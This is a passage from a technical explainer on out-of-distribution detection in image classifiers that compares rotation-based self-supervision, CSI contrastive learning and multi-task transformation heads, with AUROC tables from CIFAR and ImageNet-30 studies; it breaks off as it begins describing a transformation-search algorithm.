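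The right role for an operation depends on the data. Cars hardly ever appear upside down in photographs, so rotating a picture of a car shifts it away from the training distribution. But a parked aeroplane seen from above can point in any direction, so an aerial photograph still looks ordinary after rotation, and a model should probably ignore the rotation. Tack and colleagues mention steel surfaces and textiles as other images that look the same after rotation.

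They also tried some operations in both roles, in one-class tests on CIFAR-10. Their basic network learned to ignore the loss of colour in greyscale copies, and its average AUROC was 87.9%. Without greyscale copies, the average fell to 78.4%. When the network learned to tell greyscale copies apart instead, the average was 88.3%, so greyscale worked about equally well in either role. Rotation worked better when the network learned to treat rotated copies as different, which raised the average from 87.9% to 94.3%. Teaching the network to ignore rotation lowered it to 76.5%.

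### How a choice of transformation fails

**The training images look the same afterwards.** Suppose the training images are close-ups of gravel and the task is to name one of $k = 4$ rotations. Let $p_j(x')$ be the probability density of an image $x'$ among gravel images rotated by $T_j$. If rotation makes no difference to gravel, all the $p_j$ are equal, and the probability that rotation $j$ produced $x'$ is

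$$P(j \mid x') = \frac{p_j(x')}{\sum_{i} p_i(x')} = \frac{1}{4}$$

No network can do better than chance on new gravel images, so the average probability it gives the right rotation is 0.25. An outlier on which the network's features fail completely also gets 0.25, as the previous section showed, so the score can't separate such an outlier from the gravel images.

Some images look the same after only some of the rotations. A handwritten 8 looks much the same upside down, but lies on its side after a quarter turn. The best a network can do is split its probability between two rotations, which gives the right one about 0.5. Guessing evenly among all four rotations still gives 0.25, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images shrinks from 0.75 to 0.25. The digit 0 has the same problem, and a perfectly round 0 would be as bad as gravel because it would look the same after every rotation.

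Detection can fail when a transformation is easy to recognise on any image. A network can learn to spot a black patch on a photograph, for example, without learning what the photograph shows. In *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) trained networks to recognise such patches on images of one CIFAR-10 class, then used failure at the task to detect images of another class. The average AUROC was 50.5%, about chance.

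**The model ignores the feature that marks the outlier.** A detector trained on the handwritten digit 6, with rotation as an invariance augmentation, would learn that an upside-down 6 is still a 6, so it would accept every 9. A network trained to identify rotations instead would probably mistake an upright 9 for a 6 turned by 180 degrees. It would be confidently wrong for all four rotations, and the 9 would get a very low score.

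Yoo and colleagues tested whether a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore an original image from an altered copy, could detect 9s after training on 6s. The detection score is the difference between an image and the network's reconstruction of it. An ordinary autoencoder, trained only to reproduce 6s, reached an AUROC of 54.9%. A denoising autoencoder trained to turn rotated 6s upright reached 90.3%, because it also turned the 9s into 6s, which gave them high scores.

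### CSI: learning by comparison

The detectors in the previous section learn by identifying which transformation was applied to an image. Tack and colleagues' method, CSI ("contrasting shifted instances"), combines this task with *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns which images belong together.

The contrastive part builds on an existing method, SimCLR. For every image in a batch, a program makes two random versions by cropping, mirroring, changing the colours and sometimes removing them. The encoder and a small extra network turn each version $x$ into a vector $z(x)$. The two versions of the same image are partners, called positives, and all the other versions in the batch are negatives. The loss for a version $x$ with partner $x^+$ is

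$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{x^-} e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum runs over the negatives, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.5. The loss is softmax cross-entropy with the partner as the correct answer. Because partners differ in crop and colour, the network learns to ignore those changes.

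CSI first rotates every image in the batch by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats each result as a separate image. For an upright image of a dog, another upright version of the same dog is still the positive, but rotated versions of that dog are now negatives, along with all the other dogs.

For example, suppose an upright dog has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of two other dogs, which serve as negatives. The loss is 0.34. Replacing one of the negatives with a rotated copy of the same dog, with a similarity of 0.8, raises the loss to 0.70. Training lowers the loss by moving the rotated copy's vector away from the upright dog's.

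CSI also adds a linear head to the encoder to predict which rotation was applied to an image, using a cross-entropy loss. Training minimises the unweighted sum of this loss and the contrastive loss.

#### The detection score

A new image gets a contrastive score that is high for familiar images:

$$s_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m \, \mathrm{sim}(x_m, x) \cdot \lVert z(x) \rVert$$

The first factor is the image's similarity to the closest training image $x_m$, and the second is the length of the image's own vector. The benefit of length is surprising because the loss uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening two vectors is an easy way to reduce the angle between them, and that training does this mainly for in-domain images. On one-class CIFAR-10, length alone gave an AUROC of 92.7%, similarity alone 90.1%, and their product 93.3%.

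The full score adds up the results for all four rotations $S$:

$$s_{\text{CSI}}(x) = \sum_{S} \big[\, a_S \, s_{\text{con}}(S(x)) + b_S \, f_S(S(x)) \,\big]$$

For each rotation, the program compares the new image with training images rotated by the same angle. The term $f_S$ is the naming head's logit for the correct rotation. The scale factors $a_S$ and $b_S$ are each one divided by the average of the corresponding term over the training images, so that no rotation dominates.

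Tack and colleagues then average the score over versions of each image with random crops and colour changes. Using 40 versions instead of four raised the average AUROC from 92.2% to 94.1%, and restricting the crops to a typical size raised it to 94.3%. Replacing the full training set in the comparison with representative vectors, only 1% as many, reduced computation with almost no loss in performance on CIFAR-10.

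#### Results

The table compares CSI with the rotation and translation heads of Hendrycks and colleagues. All networks are ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and the figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Training data | OOD data | Rotation and translation heads | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | Other nine classes | 89.8 | 94.3 |
| One CIFAR-100 group | Other 19 groups | 79.8 | 89.6 |
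| CIFAR-10, unlabelled | SVHN | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10, unlabelled | CIFAR-100 | 82.3 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet-30, unlabelled | Places365 | 53.1 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet-30, unlabelled | Dog breeds | 77.8 | 97.1 |

The gains were usually largest where the older detector did badly. On Places365, it had performed close to chance, perhaps because scenes have an obvious top and bottom.

However, the shifting transformation accounts for only part of this. SimCLR without any rotations averaged 87.9% on one-class CIFAR-10. Adding only the naming head raised this to 88.6%, adding only the rotated copies as negatives raised it to 91.6%, and adding both raised it to 94.3%. Each variant used the score that matched its training, so these gains mix the effects of better features and a better score.

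The rotated negatives did not improve classification. A simple classifier using the learned features reached 90.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after CSI training, compared with 90.5% after SimCLR. Features that work about equally well for classifying images can therefore differ in how well they work for detecting outliers.

Some pairs of classes remain difficult to tell apart. A network trained on cats reached only 67.0% against dogs, and one trained on deer reached 69.0% against horses. A network trained on cars reached 95.0% against trucks, but one trained on trucks reached only 72.3% against cars. The resemblance between two classes can't fully explain these results, since it is the same whichever class the network is trained on.

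Tack and colleagues also adapted CSI to labelled data by treating each combination of class and rotation as a separate class. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, this raised AUROC from 85.8% with ordinary training to 90.5%. Averaging predictions over the four rotations raised it further to 92.2%. Supervised contrastive learning without rotations gave 88.6%.

### Measuring how foreign a transformation makes an image

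Tack and colleagues choose the shifting transformation using only in-domain images. They train SimCLR on these images without the candidate transformation, compute $s_{\text{con}}$ for ordinary images and transformed copies, and calculate the AUROC, treating the copies as outliers. They call this AUROC the transformation's *OOD-ness*. A value near 50% means that the score doesn't separate the copies from ordinary images, so the transformation hardly shifts them.

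They compared OOD-ness with detection performance on one-class CIFAR-10, where the network without any of these transformations averaged 87.9%:

| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC when ignored | AUROC when used as a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel filter (keeps only edges) | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Cutout (erases a patch) | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
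| Shuffling parts of the image | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |

All six transformations improved detection when used as shifts, and the two with the highest OOD-ness helped most. These two also did the most damage when the network learned to ignore them. OOD-ness was of little use for ranking the other four. Cutout had the third-highest OOD-ness but gave the second-smallest gain, though the gains from these four were within one point of each other.

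Tack and colleagues want samples that are OOD-like "yet semantically meaningful", but OOD-ness measures only the first property. Replacing every image with television static would presumably give an OOD-ness close to 100%, but learning to tell dogs from static would teach the network little about dogs, so someone still has to propose sensible candidate transformations. Greyscale works as a shift, but its OOD-ness would probably be misleadingly low because SimCLR has already learned to ignore it.

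#### Rotation on textures

Tack and colleagues then trained on the Describable Textures Dataset, a collection of texture photographs, and used images of textiles as outliers. The OOD-ness was 50.6% for rotation, meaning the network barely distinguished rotated textures from unrotated ones, and 75.7% for Gaussian noise. SimCLR alone detected the textiles with an AUROC of 70.3%. Adding rotation as a shift lowered this to 65.9%, and adding noise raised it to 80.1%.

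This is the best evidence for the OOD-ness test, because the test predicted that the usually favoured transformation would fail without using any textile images. But it covers only one pair of image sets and two transformations. Noise might have worked better because it is foreign to textures, as Tack and colleagues argue, or because fine grain happens to distinguish the textiles. If the second explanation is right, noise could do badly at detecting other outliers.

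### Rotation on CIFAR-100

Rotation can also be a poor choice for photographs of objects. Mohseni and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30 with rotation, translation, blurring, sharpening, colour jitter, Gaussian noise and cutout, singly and in pairs. For each training set, they tested the networks on one OOD set. Rotation was the best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 but among the worst on CIFAR-100, where sharpening and colour jitter did best.

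It is a little surprising that sharpening helps. A network can probably recognise that an image has been sharpened without recognising what it shows, and Golan and El-Yaniv dropped sharpening because it made their one-class detector worse. In the labelled setting, though, training on altered images may also improve the features that the class head uses. A transformation could then help detection even if the head trained to recognise it is correct on every outlier.

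Results from one test set per training set are enough to refute the idea that rotation is always best, but they can't show why the ranking changed, because the training images and the outliers changed together. Mohseni and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, but it could equally come from the outliers. There are also 28 ways to choose one or two of the seven transformations, and the best-scoring choice may have come first because of a peculiarity of the one test set.

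Tack and colleagues found that widely used small versions of LSUN and ImageNet contained noise from faulty resizing. Their score, which uses no neural network and measures only how much neighbouring pixels differ, separated these images from CIFAR-10 with AUROCs of 95.7% and 90.5%. On correctly resized versions, the figures fell to 44.1% and 52.8%. A transformation that makes a network sensitive to pixel noise might therefore appear to work very well on the faulty sets but fail on the corrected ones.

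Other results help to separate the effects of the training data and the outliers. Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2022), in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the conference version of their work, compared an ordinary classifier with the rotation-based detector of Hendrycks and colleagues. They used five of the same OOD sets for both CIFAR training sets. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, when the rotation-based detector replaces the ordinary classifier:

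| OOD set | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | +8.6 | +7.1 |
| SVHN | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| ImageNet | +4.6 | −1.0 |
| Places365 | +4.2 | −1.5 |
| LSUN | +3.7 | −1.9 |

Each row uses the same outliers for every training set, and in three of the five rows, whether rotation helps or hurts depends on the training set. The outliers matter too. For a CIFAR-100 model, rotation improves detection on Textures but worsens it on Places365, so a recommendation based on only one of them would depend on which was chosen. Losses of one or two points could be noise, but the loss on CIFAR-10 images, which serve as near-OOD data for the CIFAR-100 model, was 3.5 points.

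Combining transformations might make the choice of each one matter less. In CSI, adding noise, blur or shuffling to rotation raised the one-class CIFAR-10 average from 94.3% to at most 94.7%. The gain was small, but rotation was already a good choice on CIFAR-10. Adding a second transformation where the first is a poor choice would be a more informative test.

### Do the transformations have to match the outliers?

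Yoo and colleagues argue that which transformation works depends on the outliers to be detected. In their view, a transformed training image acts as an artificial outlier, and detection succeeds to the extent that these artificial outliers resemble the real ones. They call this resemblance *alignment*.

They tested 13 alterations in three kinds of detector:

- The *augmentation predictor* names the alteration, as in Golan and El-Yaniv's method.
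- The *denoising autoencoder* restores the original from the altered copy.
- *DeepSAD* maps normal images close to a central point and altered copies far from it, and scores a new image by its distance from that point.

The last two have counterparts that train without altered copies, so Yoo and colleagues could check whether an alteration did harm.

The study has 420 detection tasks. In 60 of them, the researchers made the outliers by erasing a patch of the image, flipping it upside down or inverting its colours, for each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and of SVHN. The other 360 tasks use one class as normal and another as the outlier, for all 90 ordered pairs of classes in each of four data sets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and two sets of small grey images).

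These are the average AUROCs of the augmentation predictor on CIFAR-10, in percent. "Geometric mixture" combines rotations, flips and shifts.

| Alteration learned | Outliers: erased patch | Outliers: flipped | Outliers: inverted colours | Outliers: another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased patch | 79.7 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Flip | 63.9 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 78.0 |
| Inverted colours | 64.5 | 71.7 | 99.4 | 75.3 |
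| Geometric mixture | 76.0 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 86.3 |

For each kind of artificial outlier, training with the matching alteration gave the best detection, and the same was true of the other two detectors. The strength of the alteration also mattered. When the outliers were images with erased patches averaging 19% of the image's width, training the autoencoder on patches of up to 40% helped, but patches of 60% or more made detection worse than training with no alteration.

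Poorly chosen transformations often made detection worse. When the outliers were images with erased patches, nine of the 13 transformations made the autoencoder significantly worse than an ordinary autoencoder, and only the three that change a small part of the image improved it. When the outliers came from other classes, rotation and flipping helped most, but five of the 13 transformations made DeepSAD significantly worse.

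Detection of particular classes can also get worse while the average improves. With airplanes as the normal class, rotation made DeepSAD better on average and better at detecting birds, frogs and deer, but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which it had detected easily without rotation. Yoo and colleagues suggest that cars and trucks are already easy to separate from airplanes because their pictures show the ground, and that training on rotated airplanes directs the detector towards outliers with sky in them.

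The results for artificial outliers are nearly inevitable, since training a detector on flipped images and then testing it on flipped images amounts to training on the test outliers. Yoo and colleagues concede that their finding may seem obvious. Where the outliers are real objects, nobody has independently measured alignment, meaning how closely the altered images resemble the outliers. Yoo and colleagues infer from rotation's success that rotated images resemble other classes in some relevant way, but they could have inferred the same of any alteration that performed best. Alignment also can't be the only thing that matters, because the best alteration for detecting other CIFAR-10 classes depended on the detector: flipping for the autoencoder, inverted colours for DeepSAD and the geometric mixture for the predictor.

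### The charge of cherry-picking

Yoo and colleagues use these results to accuse researchers in their field of calling detectors unsupervised while choosing transformations that suit the outliers in the benchmark, sometimes different ones for different benchmarks in the same paper. They argue that the reported figures therefore overstate how well the method would detect unknown outliers.

The accusation has some support. Yoo and colleagues cite work on industrial defects in which pasting a small piece of an image elsewhere averaged 90.9%, compared with 73.1% for rotation. Anyone who knows that the defects are small and local, like scratches and cracks, can guess which alteration will work better. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen make a related charge about detecting anomalies in graphs, such as networks of accounts and payments. Their paper, *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised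 Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025), reports that many recent studies use labelled anomalies to choose their settings, and so severely overestimate performance. The problem also extends beyond self-supervised training. *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2025) compared 13 common algorithms on nearly 500 data sets and found that settings often made more difference than the choice of algorithm.

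Every detector needs some assumption about outliers. For any detection score, we can collect the out-of-distribution images that it rates as most familiar, and the detector will do worse than chance on that collection. No method can detect everything well, so a method that works must detect some kinds of outliers better than others.

A detector that works on photographs has to be built on a guess about which unfamiliar images are likely to turn up. Yoo and colleagues note that one could instead draw artificial outliers evenly from the whole space of possible inputs, which favours no kind of outlier. With enough samples, a classifier trained this way would learn where the normal data lie. But a small CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and almost every image drawn evenly from that space is static, so getting anywhere near a dog by chance would take far too many samples to be practical.

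*Detecting semantic anomalies* goes further by making the guess part of the task. It argues that the outliers of practical interest differ in meaning "for a specified context", such as object recognition. On this view, someone building a detector for new kinds of object may choose rotation because objects usually have an upright position, which is ordinary expert knowledge, much like knowing that defects are small.

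I think the reply rebuts the objection that using prior knowledge is cheating, but not the objection that the transformations were chosen after seeing the test results.

A researcher who picks rotation because they expect outliers to be new objects, and says so before testing, could be wrong. They would avoid that risk by testing ten transformations first and then picking the best.

Neither argument helps a rule that uses in-domain data alone, such as the OOD-ness test. The normal images are the same in every column of the CIFAR-10 table above, so such a rule must recommend the same alteration for all four kinds of outlier, even though the best alteration depends on the kind. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) avoids this limit by tuning the alteration on unlabelled data that contain some of the anomalies. It reports learning different settings for different anomalies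 with the same normal data.

The effect of this limit depends on how specialised the alterations are. For the augmentation predictor, the geometric mixture was best against other classes and within four points of the best against erased patches and flips, but 11 points behind the best on inverted colours. It averaged 86.2% over these four kinds of outlier, compared with 80.4% for flipping, the best single alteration. A detector that learns several transformations can therefore be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which outliers to expect, even if it's rarely the best for any particular kind.

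## Learning several transformations in one network

Golan and El-Yaniv's network had one output for every combination of flip, shift and rotation. That design becomes impractical as the number of transformations grows. Seven transformations at four levels each would need 4⁷ = 16,384 outputs. Using a separate head for each transformation, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for rotation and shifts, would need only 28.

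Mohseni and colleagues also use separate heads, but choose from seven transformations and work mainly in the labelled setting. Rotation and translation move the pixels. The other five change the pixel values: blurring, sharpening, colour jitter (changes to brightness, contrast and colour), Gaussian noise (a random number added to each pixel) and cutout. Each transformation has a few fixed levels, such as the four rotation angles, and a network learns to predict which level was applied.

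### One encoder and many heads

All tasks share one encoder, and each has its own two-layer head. The network trains on small groups of images called mini-batches, adjusting its parameters after each one. Training applies every level of every chosen transformation to each mini-batch, so all the heads learn at the same time.

For a labelled image $x_i$ with class $y_i$, the main head has the usual cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}$. The other heads work on altered images. If there are $N$ chosen transformations, their loss is

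$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n \sum_{i} \ell\big(f_n(T_n(x_i)),\, \hat{y}_i\big)$$

where $f_n$ is the shared encoder followed by the head for transformation $n$, $\ell$ is cross-entropy, and $\lambda_n$ sets how much the transformation counts. The target $\hat{y}_i$ can be either of two things:

- In the *self-supervised loss*, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ssl}}$, it is the level of the transformation, so the head learns to say "rotated by 90 degrees".
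- In the *supervised loss*, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$, it is the class of the original image, so the head learns to say "truck" even though the truck is lying on its side.

The full version of the method adds both to the main loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lambda_0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ssl}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$$

Suppose the network uses only rotation and blurring, with weights of 1 and 0.2, and the naming losses for one image are 0.5 and 1.2. The self-supervised loss is then (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.2)/2 = 0.37. Blurring has the higher loss but contributes less than a third of the total. If its weight were zero, blurring would have no effect on the encoder. Mohseni and colleagues choose both the transformations and the weights using in-domain data alone.

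One auxiliary loss trains the network to detect that a truck has been rotated, and the other trains it to recognise the truck regardless of rotation. The two losses need not conflict, because the features can contain both pieces of information and each head can use the part it needs. CSI, by contrast, requires a choice for each transformation between training the network to ignore it and training the network to detect it. Mohseni and colleagues present adjustable weights as an alternative to this choice.

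The supervised loss resembles ordinary data augmentation, in which a classifier trains on transformed images with unchanged labels. Two well-known augmentation methods are AutoAugment, which searches for combinations of transformations that raise validation accuracy, and RandAugment, which picks transformations at random and applies them at a common strength. Both methods use one class head for all images and don't train the network to identify transformations. They also use different transformations from those in Mohseni and colleagues' pool. So if the multi-task network detects outliers better than a network trained with one of these methods, the reason could be the task of identifying transformations, the extra heads or the choice of transformations.

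### What sharing an encoder could add

Seven heads on one shared encoder need fewer parameters than seven separate networks, each with its own encoder, because each head is small. Training still takes a lot of computation, since the encoder has to process all the altered copies.

Sharing the encoder may also improve its features. An encoder that also feeds a class head has to represent objects, even if the shift head relies on a shortcut such as the line of symmetry at a reflected border. Sharing doesn't remove the shortcut, but this is probably less of a problem for a score based on class predictions than for one based on identifying the transformation.

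The tasks can also interfere with each other. Kanakis, Bruggemann and colleagues report that this *task interference* is common in networks with several tasks and can make a shared network significantly worse at a task than a network trained on that task alone. An encoder has limited capacity, and detail that helps it distinguish two levels of noise may be useless for distinguishing a cat from a dog. The weights $\lambda$ offer some protection, because a low weight limits the influence of an unhelpful task.

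### Scoring with and without class labels

With class labels, an image can be scored in two ways. The faster one uses only the main head and measures how far its class probabilities are from uniform. The other, an ensemble score, combines the predictions of the main and auxiliary heads, weighted by $\lambda$. If the main head is overconfident about an outlier, some auxiliary heads may give less confident predictions, which reduce the overconfidence in the combined score. However, the heads share an encoder, so their errors are likely to overlap more than those of separately trained networks.

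Without class labels, there is no main head, so the detector extends the logarithmic rotation score to several heads and adds up their weighted losses:

$$s(x) = \sum_{n} \lambda_n\, \ell\big(f_n(T_n(x)),\, t_n\big)$$

Here $t_n$ is the correct level, and a higher score means a more suspicious image.

The weights matter because some tasks are difficult even on familiar images. Take a slightly out-of-focus photograph of a dog and a sharp photograph of a frog, for a network trained on dogs. These losses are invented:

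| | Rotation loss | Blurring loss | Score, both weights 1 | Score, blurring weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog, out of focus** | 0.08 | 2.00 | 2.08 | 0.48 |
| **Frog, sharp** | 1.15 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.17 |

With equal weights, the dog appears more likely to be out-of-distribution than the frog, because the blurring head can't distinguish a photograph that was already soft from one that the program blurred. Reducing the weight of blurring corrects the ranking.

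The same $\lambda$ values weight the tasks in both training and scoring. This makes sense insofar as a head that hardly trained should contribute little to the score. But a task could improve the encoder even if its own head detects outliers poorly, and a single $\lambda$ can't give that task a high weight in training and a low one in scoring.

### Results with class labels

Mohseni and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on three image sets and compared them with five other approaches. Supervised contrastive learning pulls images of the same class together. SSD also uses contrastive learning, and scores an image by its distance from the training features. "Naming" is their method with the self-supervised loss only, and "naming and class" adds the supervised loss. The figures are AUROCs in percent, averaged over six OOD sets for each training set:

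| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 88.98 | 76.84 | 87.01 |
| Rotation-based detector | 94.05 | 77.46 | 91.42 |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 92.52 | 76.88 | 92.81 |
| SSD | 92.45 | 76.35 | 94.14 |
| CSI, ensembled | 94.37 | 79.98 | 95.67 |
| Naming | 95.42 | 80.78 | 92.08 |
| Naming and class | 95.67 | 84.35 | 96.69 |

The full method has the highest average in every column, leading CSI by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, 4.4 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on ImageNet-30. The comparison does not seem to put CSI at a disadvantage. For a CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, CSI scores 92.1% in the table behind these averages, almost the same as the 92.2% in its original publication.

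Training the network only to name the transformations works well on the two CIFAR sets. On ImageNet-30, this is less than a point better than the rotation-based detector and 3.6 points worse than CSI. Adding the supervised loss improves the result by 4.6 points on ImageNet-30, but by only 0.25 on CIFAR-10.

#### CIFAR-100, one outlier set at a time

The separate results for CIFAR-100 are much less even than the averages:

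| OOD set | Ordinary classifier | Rotation-based detector | CSI, ensembled | Naming | Naming and class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.18 | 83.62 | 87.38 | 87.11 | 90.64 |
| Textures | 75.28 | 82.39 | 78.31 | 85.47 | 77.99 |
| Places365 | 76.07 | 74.57 | 78.10 | 77.87 | 92.62 |
| ImageNet | 78.53 | 77.56 | 82.41 | 80.66 | 79.25 |
| LSUN | 73.73 | 71.86 | 75.22 | 74.32 | 74.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.26 | 74.73 | 78.44 | 79.25 | 91.56 |

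The "Naming" column shows that a set of transformations chosen for CIFAR-100 beat the ordinary classifier on all four OOD sets where rotation had made detection worse, though only by 0.6 to 2.1 points. The set also beat the rotation-based detector on Textures, where rotation had already helped. This suggests that a suitable set can avoid the harm that rotation does, but not that the number of transformations explains the improvement, because the choice of transformations and the weights changed as well.

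Adding the supervised loss raised the score on Places365 by 14.8 points and on CIFAR-10 by 12.3. The score rose by 3.5 on SVHN, fell slightly on ImageNet and LSUN, and fell by 7.5 on Textures. The gain in the average comes entirely from Places365 and CIFAR-10. On the other four sets, the full method averages 80.5%, compared with 80.8% for CSI and 81.9% for naming alone.

The improvement on CIFAR-10 is notable because this is the near-OOD test, on which none of the other six methods reached 80%. The share of pairs in which the outlier is scored as more familiar than the in-domain image fell from 20.8% to 8.4%. One possible explanation is that recognising a class in many altered forms requires the network to learn its shape more precisely, which also helps it tell CIFAR-100's pickup trucks and wolves from CIFAR-10's trucks and dogs. If so, ImageNet photographs of objects should also have become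 easier to detect, but they did not.

The results for Places365 and LSUN are also hard to reconcile. Both sets contain photographs of scenes, and five of the other six methods have scores on the two sets that differ by no more than four points. The gap is 15 points for SSD, the sixth, and nearly 19 for the full method. Image preparation might be responsible, since a network trained to handle blurring and sharpening could be sensitive to how a large photograph was shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. This can't explain the gain on CIFAR-10, though, because both CIFAR sets come from the same larger collection of small images.

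For Textures, the supervised loss may have trained the network to ignore fine detail that distinguishes textures from objects. But it does not always have this effect, since on ImageNet-30 it raised the Textures result from 94.0% to 96.6%.

#### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30

On CIFAR-10, the supervised loss again helped most with Places365, raising the score from 93.7% to 98.7%, but the score on SVHN fell from 99.9% to 96.6%. The full method was the only one to score higher on Places365 than on SVHN. Without Places365, naming alone would have a higher average than the full method, 95.8% against 95.1%, and CSI would be close behind at 94.6%.

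When trained on CIFAR-10, the full method did unusually well on near-OOD images. It scored 94.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the 93.4% of outlier exposure, which trains on stand-in outliers. Outlier exposure did better on SVHN, with 98.8%. A detector based on *Gram matrices*, which checks whether the features of a trained classifier vary together in the usual way, showed the opposite pattern to the full method, with 99.5% on SVHN but only 79.0% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is probably more relevant to someone who mainly expects new kinds of object.

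The ImageNet-30 tests used flowers, birds, dogs, food, pets and textures:

| OOD set | CSI, ensembled | Naming | Naming and class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.18 | 94.19 | 97.18 |
| Birds | 94.15 | 93.34 | 96.44 |
| Dogs | 97.64 | 93.63 | 97.07 |
| Food | 89.04 | 82.51 | 96.49 |
| Pets | 98.49 | 94.82 | 96.37 |
| Textures | 98.54 | 93.99 | 96.56 |

Food accounts for the full method's lead over CSI. On the other five sets, CSI averages 97.0% and the full method 96.7%. Each of the other six methods scored lowest on Food, but the full method scored about as well there as on the other sets. Its results all fall within one point of each other, compared with a range of 9.5 points for CSI.

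The conference version adds Places365 as a seventh OOD set for ImageNet-30 but does not update the averages. Including it would raise the full method's average to 96.8% and lower CSI's to 95.5%.

Depending on the training set, one or two OOD sets account for most or all of the lead over CSI. The lead is still real, since failing badly on food is a weakness in a detector, but the averages are a poor guide to which method would do better on a kind of outlier that was not tested.

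### How much the extra heads contribute

Mohseni and colleagues also compared the two scores for labelled data. On CIFAR-100, the main head alone reached 79.30% and the ensemble of all heads 84.35%. Both figures come from the same training scheme, so the five-point difference is due to how the detector uses the network.

The ordinary classifier averaged 76.84% on CIFAR-100. Multi-task training raised the main head's score 2.5 points above that, and the ensemble added another 5.1, so about two thirds of the total gain came from using the extra heads. The main head alone would have scored slightly below CSI's 79.98%, although that figure is also for an ensemble.

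Anyone who wants a detector that needs only one pass through the network can use the main head alone, which gives a modest improvement over ordinary training with no extra computation when scoring an image. The headline result, however, depends on the ensemble. The ensemble's gain fits the idea that heads that share an encoder can make somewhat different mistakes, since combining them would hardly have helped if they all made the same ones.

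### Results without class labels

Without labels, the method averaged 96.57% on ImageNet-30 and 83.95% on CIFAR-100. Surprisingly, training with both labels and the self-supervised loss gave only 92.08% and 80.78%, so leaving out the labels apparently improved detection by 4.5 and 3.2 points. The full method, which also trains on the classes of altered images, scored only 0.1 and 0.4 points higher than the version without labels.

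Mohseni and colleagues don't explain this. A network trained with labels has all the information that one trained without them has, plus the labels, so something about the training or the score must be limiting its performance.

The most plausible cause is the score. The unlabelled detector compares each head's prediction with the transformation actually applied, while the labelled detector measures only how concentrated the predictions are, whether or not a transformation head is correct. If a rotation head confidently predicts the same rotation for every orientation of an outlier, the outlier scores as familiar on the labelled detector, but the wrong predictions are penalised on the unlabelled one. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this loss of information by adding the rotation loss to the class head's score.

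Training may also contribute to the gap. The labelled networks trained for 800 epochs, or passes through the training set, and the unlabelled ones for 200. The longer training could have made the labelled networks more confident on all images, including outliers. Learning the classes could also have interfered with learning the transformations. Scoring a labelled network by its naming losses would help separate the effect of training from that of the score. If its AUROC rose to the level of the unlabelled networks, the score would explain the gap. If not, training would explain it.

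In the one-class setting, the supervised loss doesn't help because all the images have the same label. The method averaged 90.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.0% for a fixed set of geometric tasks and 94.3% for CSI. Choosing and weighting the transformations therefore added less than a percentage point, perhaps because rotation and translation already suit CIFAR-10. CSI's advantage probably comes from contrastive learning, which lets it also use how closely a new image resembles individual training images. CSI also gains from averaging its score over many altered versions of each image.

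### Code and replication

The conference page for the paper by Mohseni and colleagues has no link to code, and there appears to be no public implementation or independent replication. Replication would be most useful for the CIFAR-100 results, because the gains on Places365 and CIFAR-10 are much larger than those on similar outliers. It could also test whether the gains persist when the images are prepared differently.

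The smaller differences are also uncertain because minor details of an experiment can change which detector comes out ahead. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski showed this in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, where they tested variations of the same kinds of ResNet and found that detection results were unstable. Mohseni and colleagues' method leads CSI by only about one point on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30, and their conference poster gives no error bars. A different random seed or a slightly different ResNet might reverse those leads.

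## Choosing and weighting transformations by in-domain validation loss

The multi-task loss needs a set of transformations $T$ and a weight $\lambda_n$ for each one. Mohseni and colleagues choose both to lower the main classification loss on held-out images from the training distribution. They hope that choices that help the network classify familiar images will also help it detect unfamiliar ones.

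Algorithm 1 of the paper first searches for the set of transformations by training many networks for a short time. It then learns their weights by computing how a small change in each weight would affect the validation loss.

### Searching for the set

The pool has seven transformations, and each can be in or out, so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible sets, including the empty one. One trial of the search goes like this:

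1. Pick a set of transformations.
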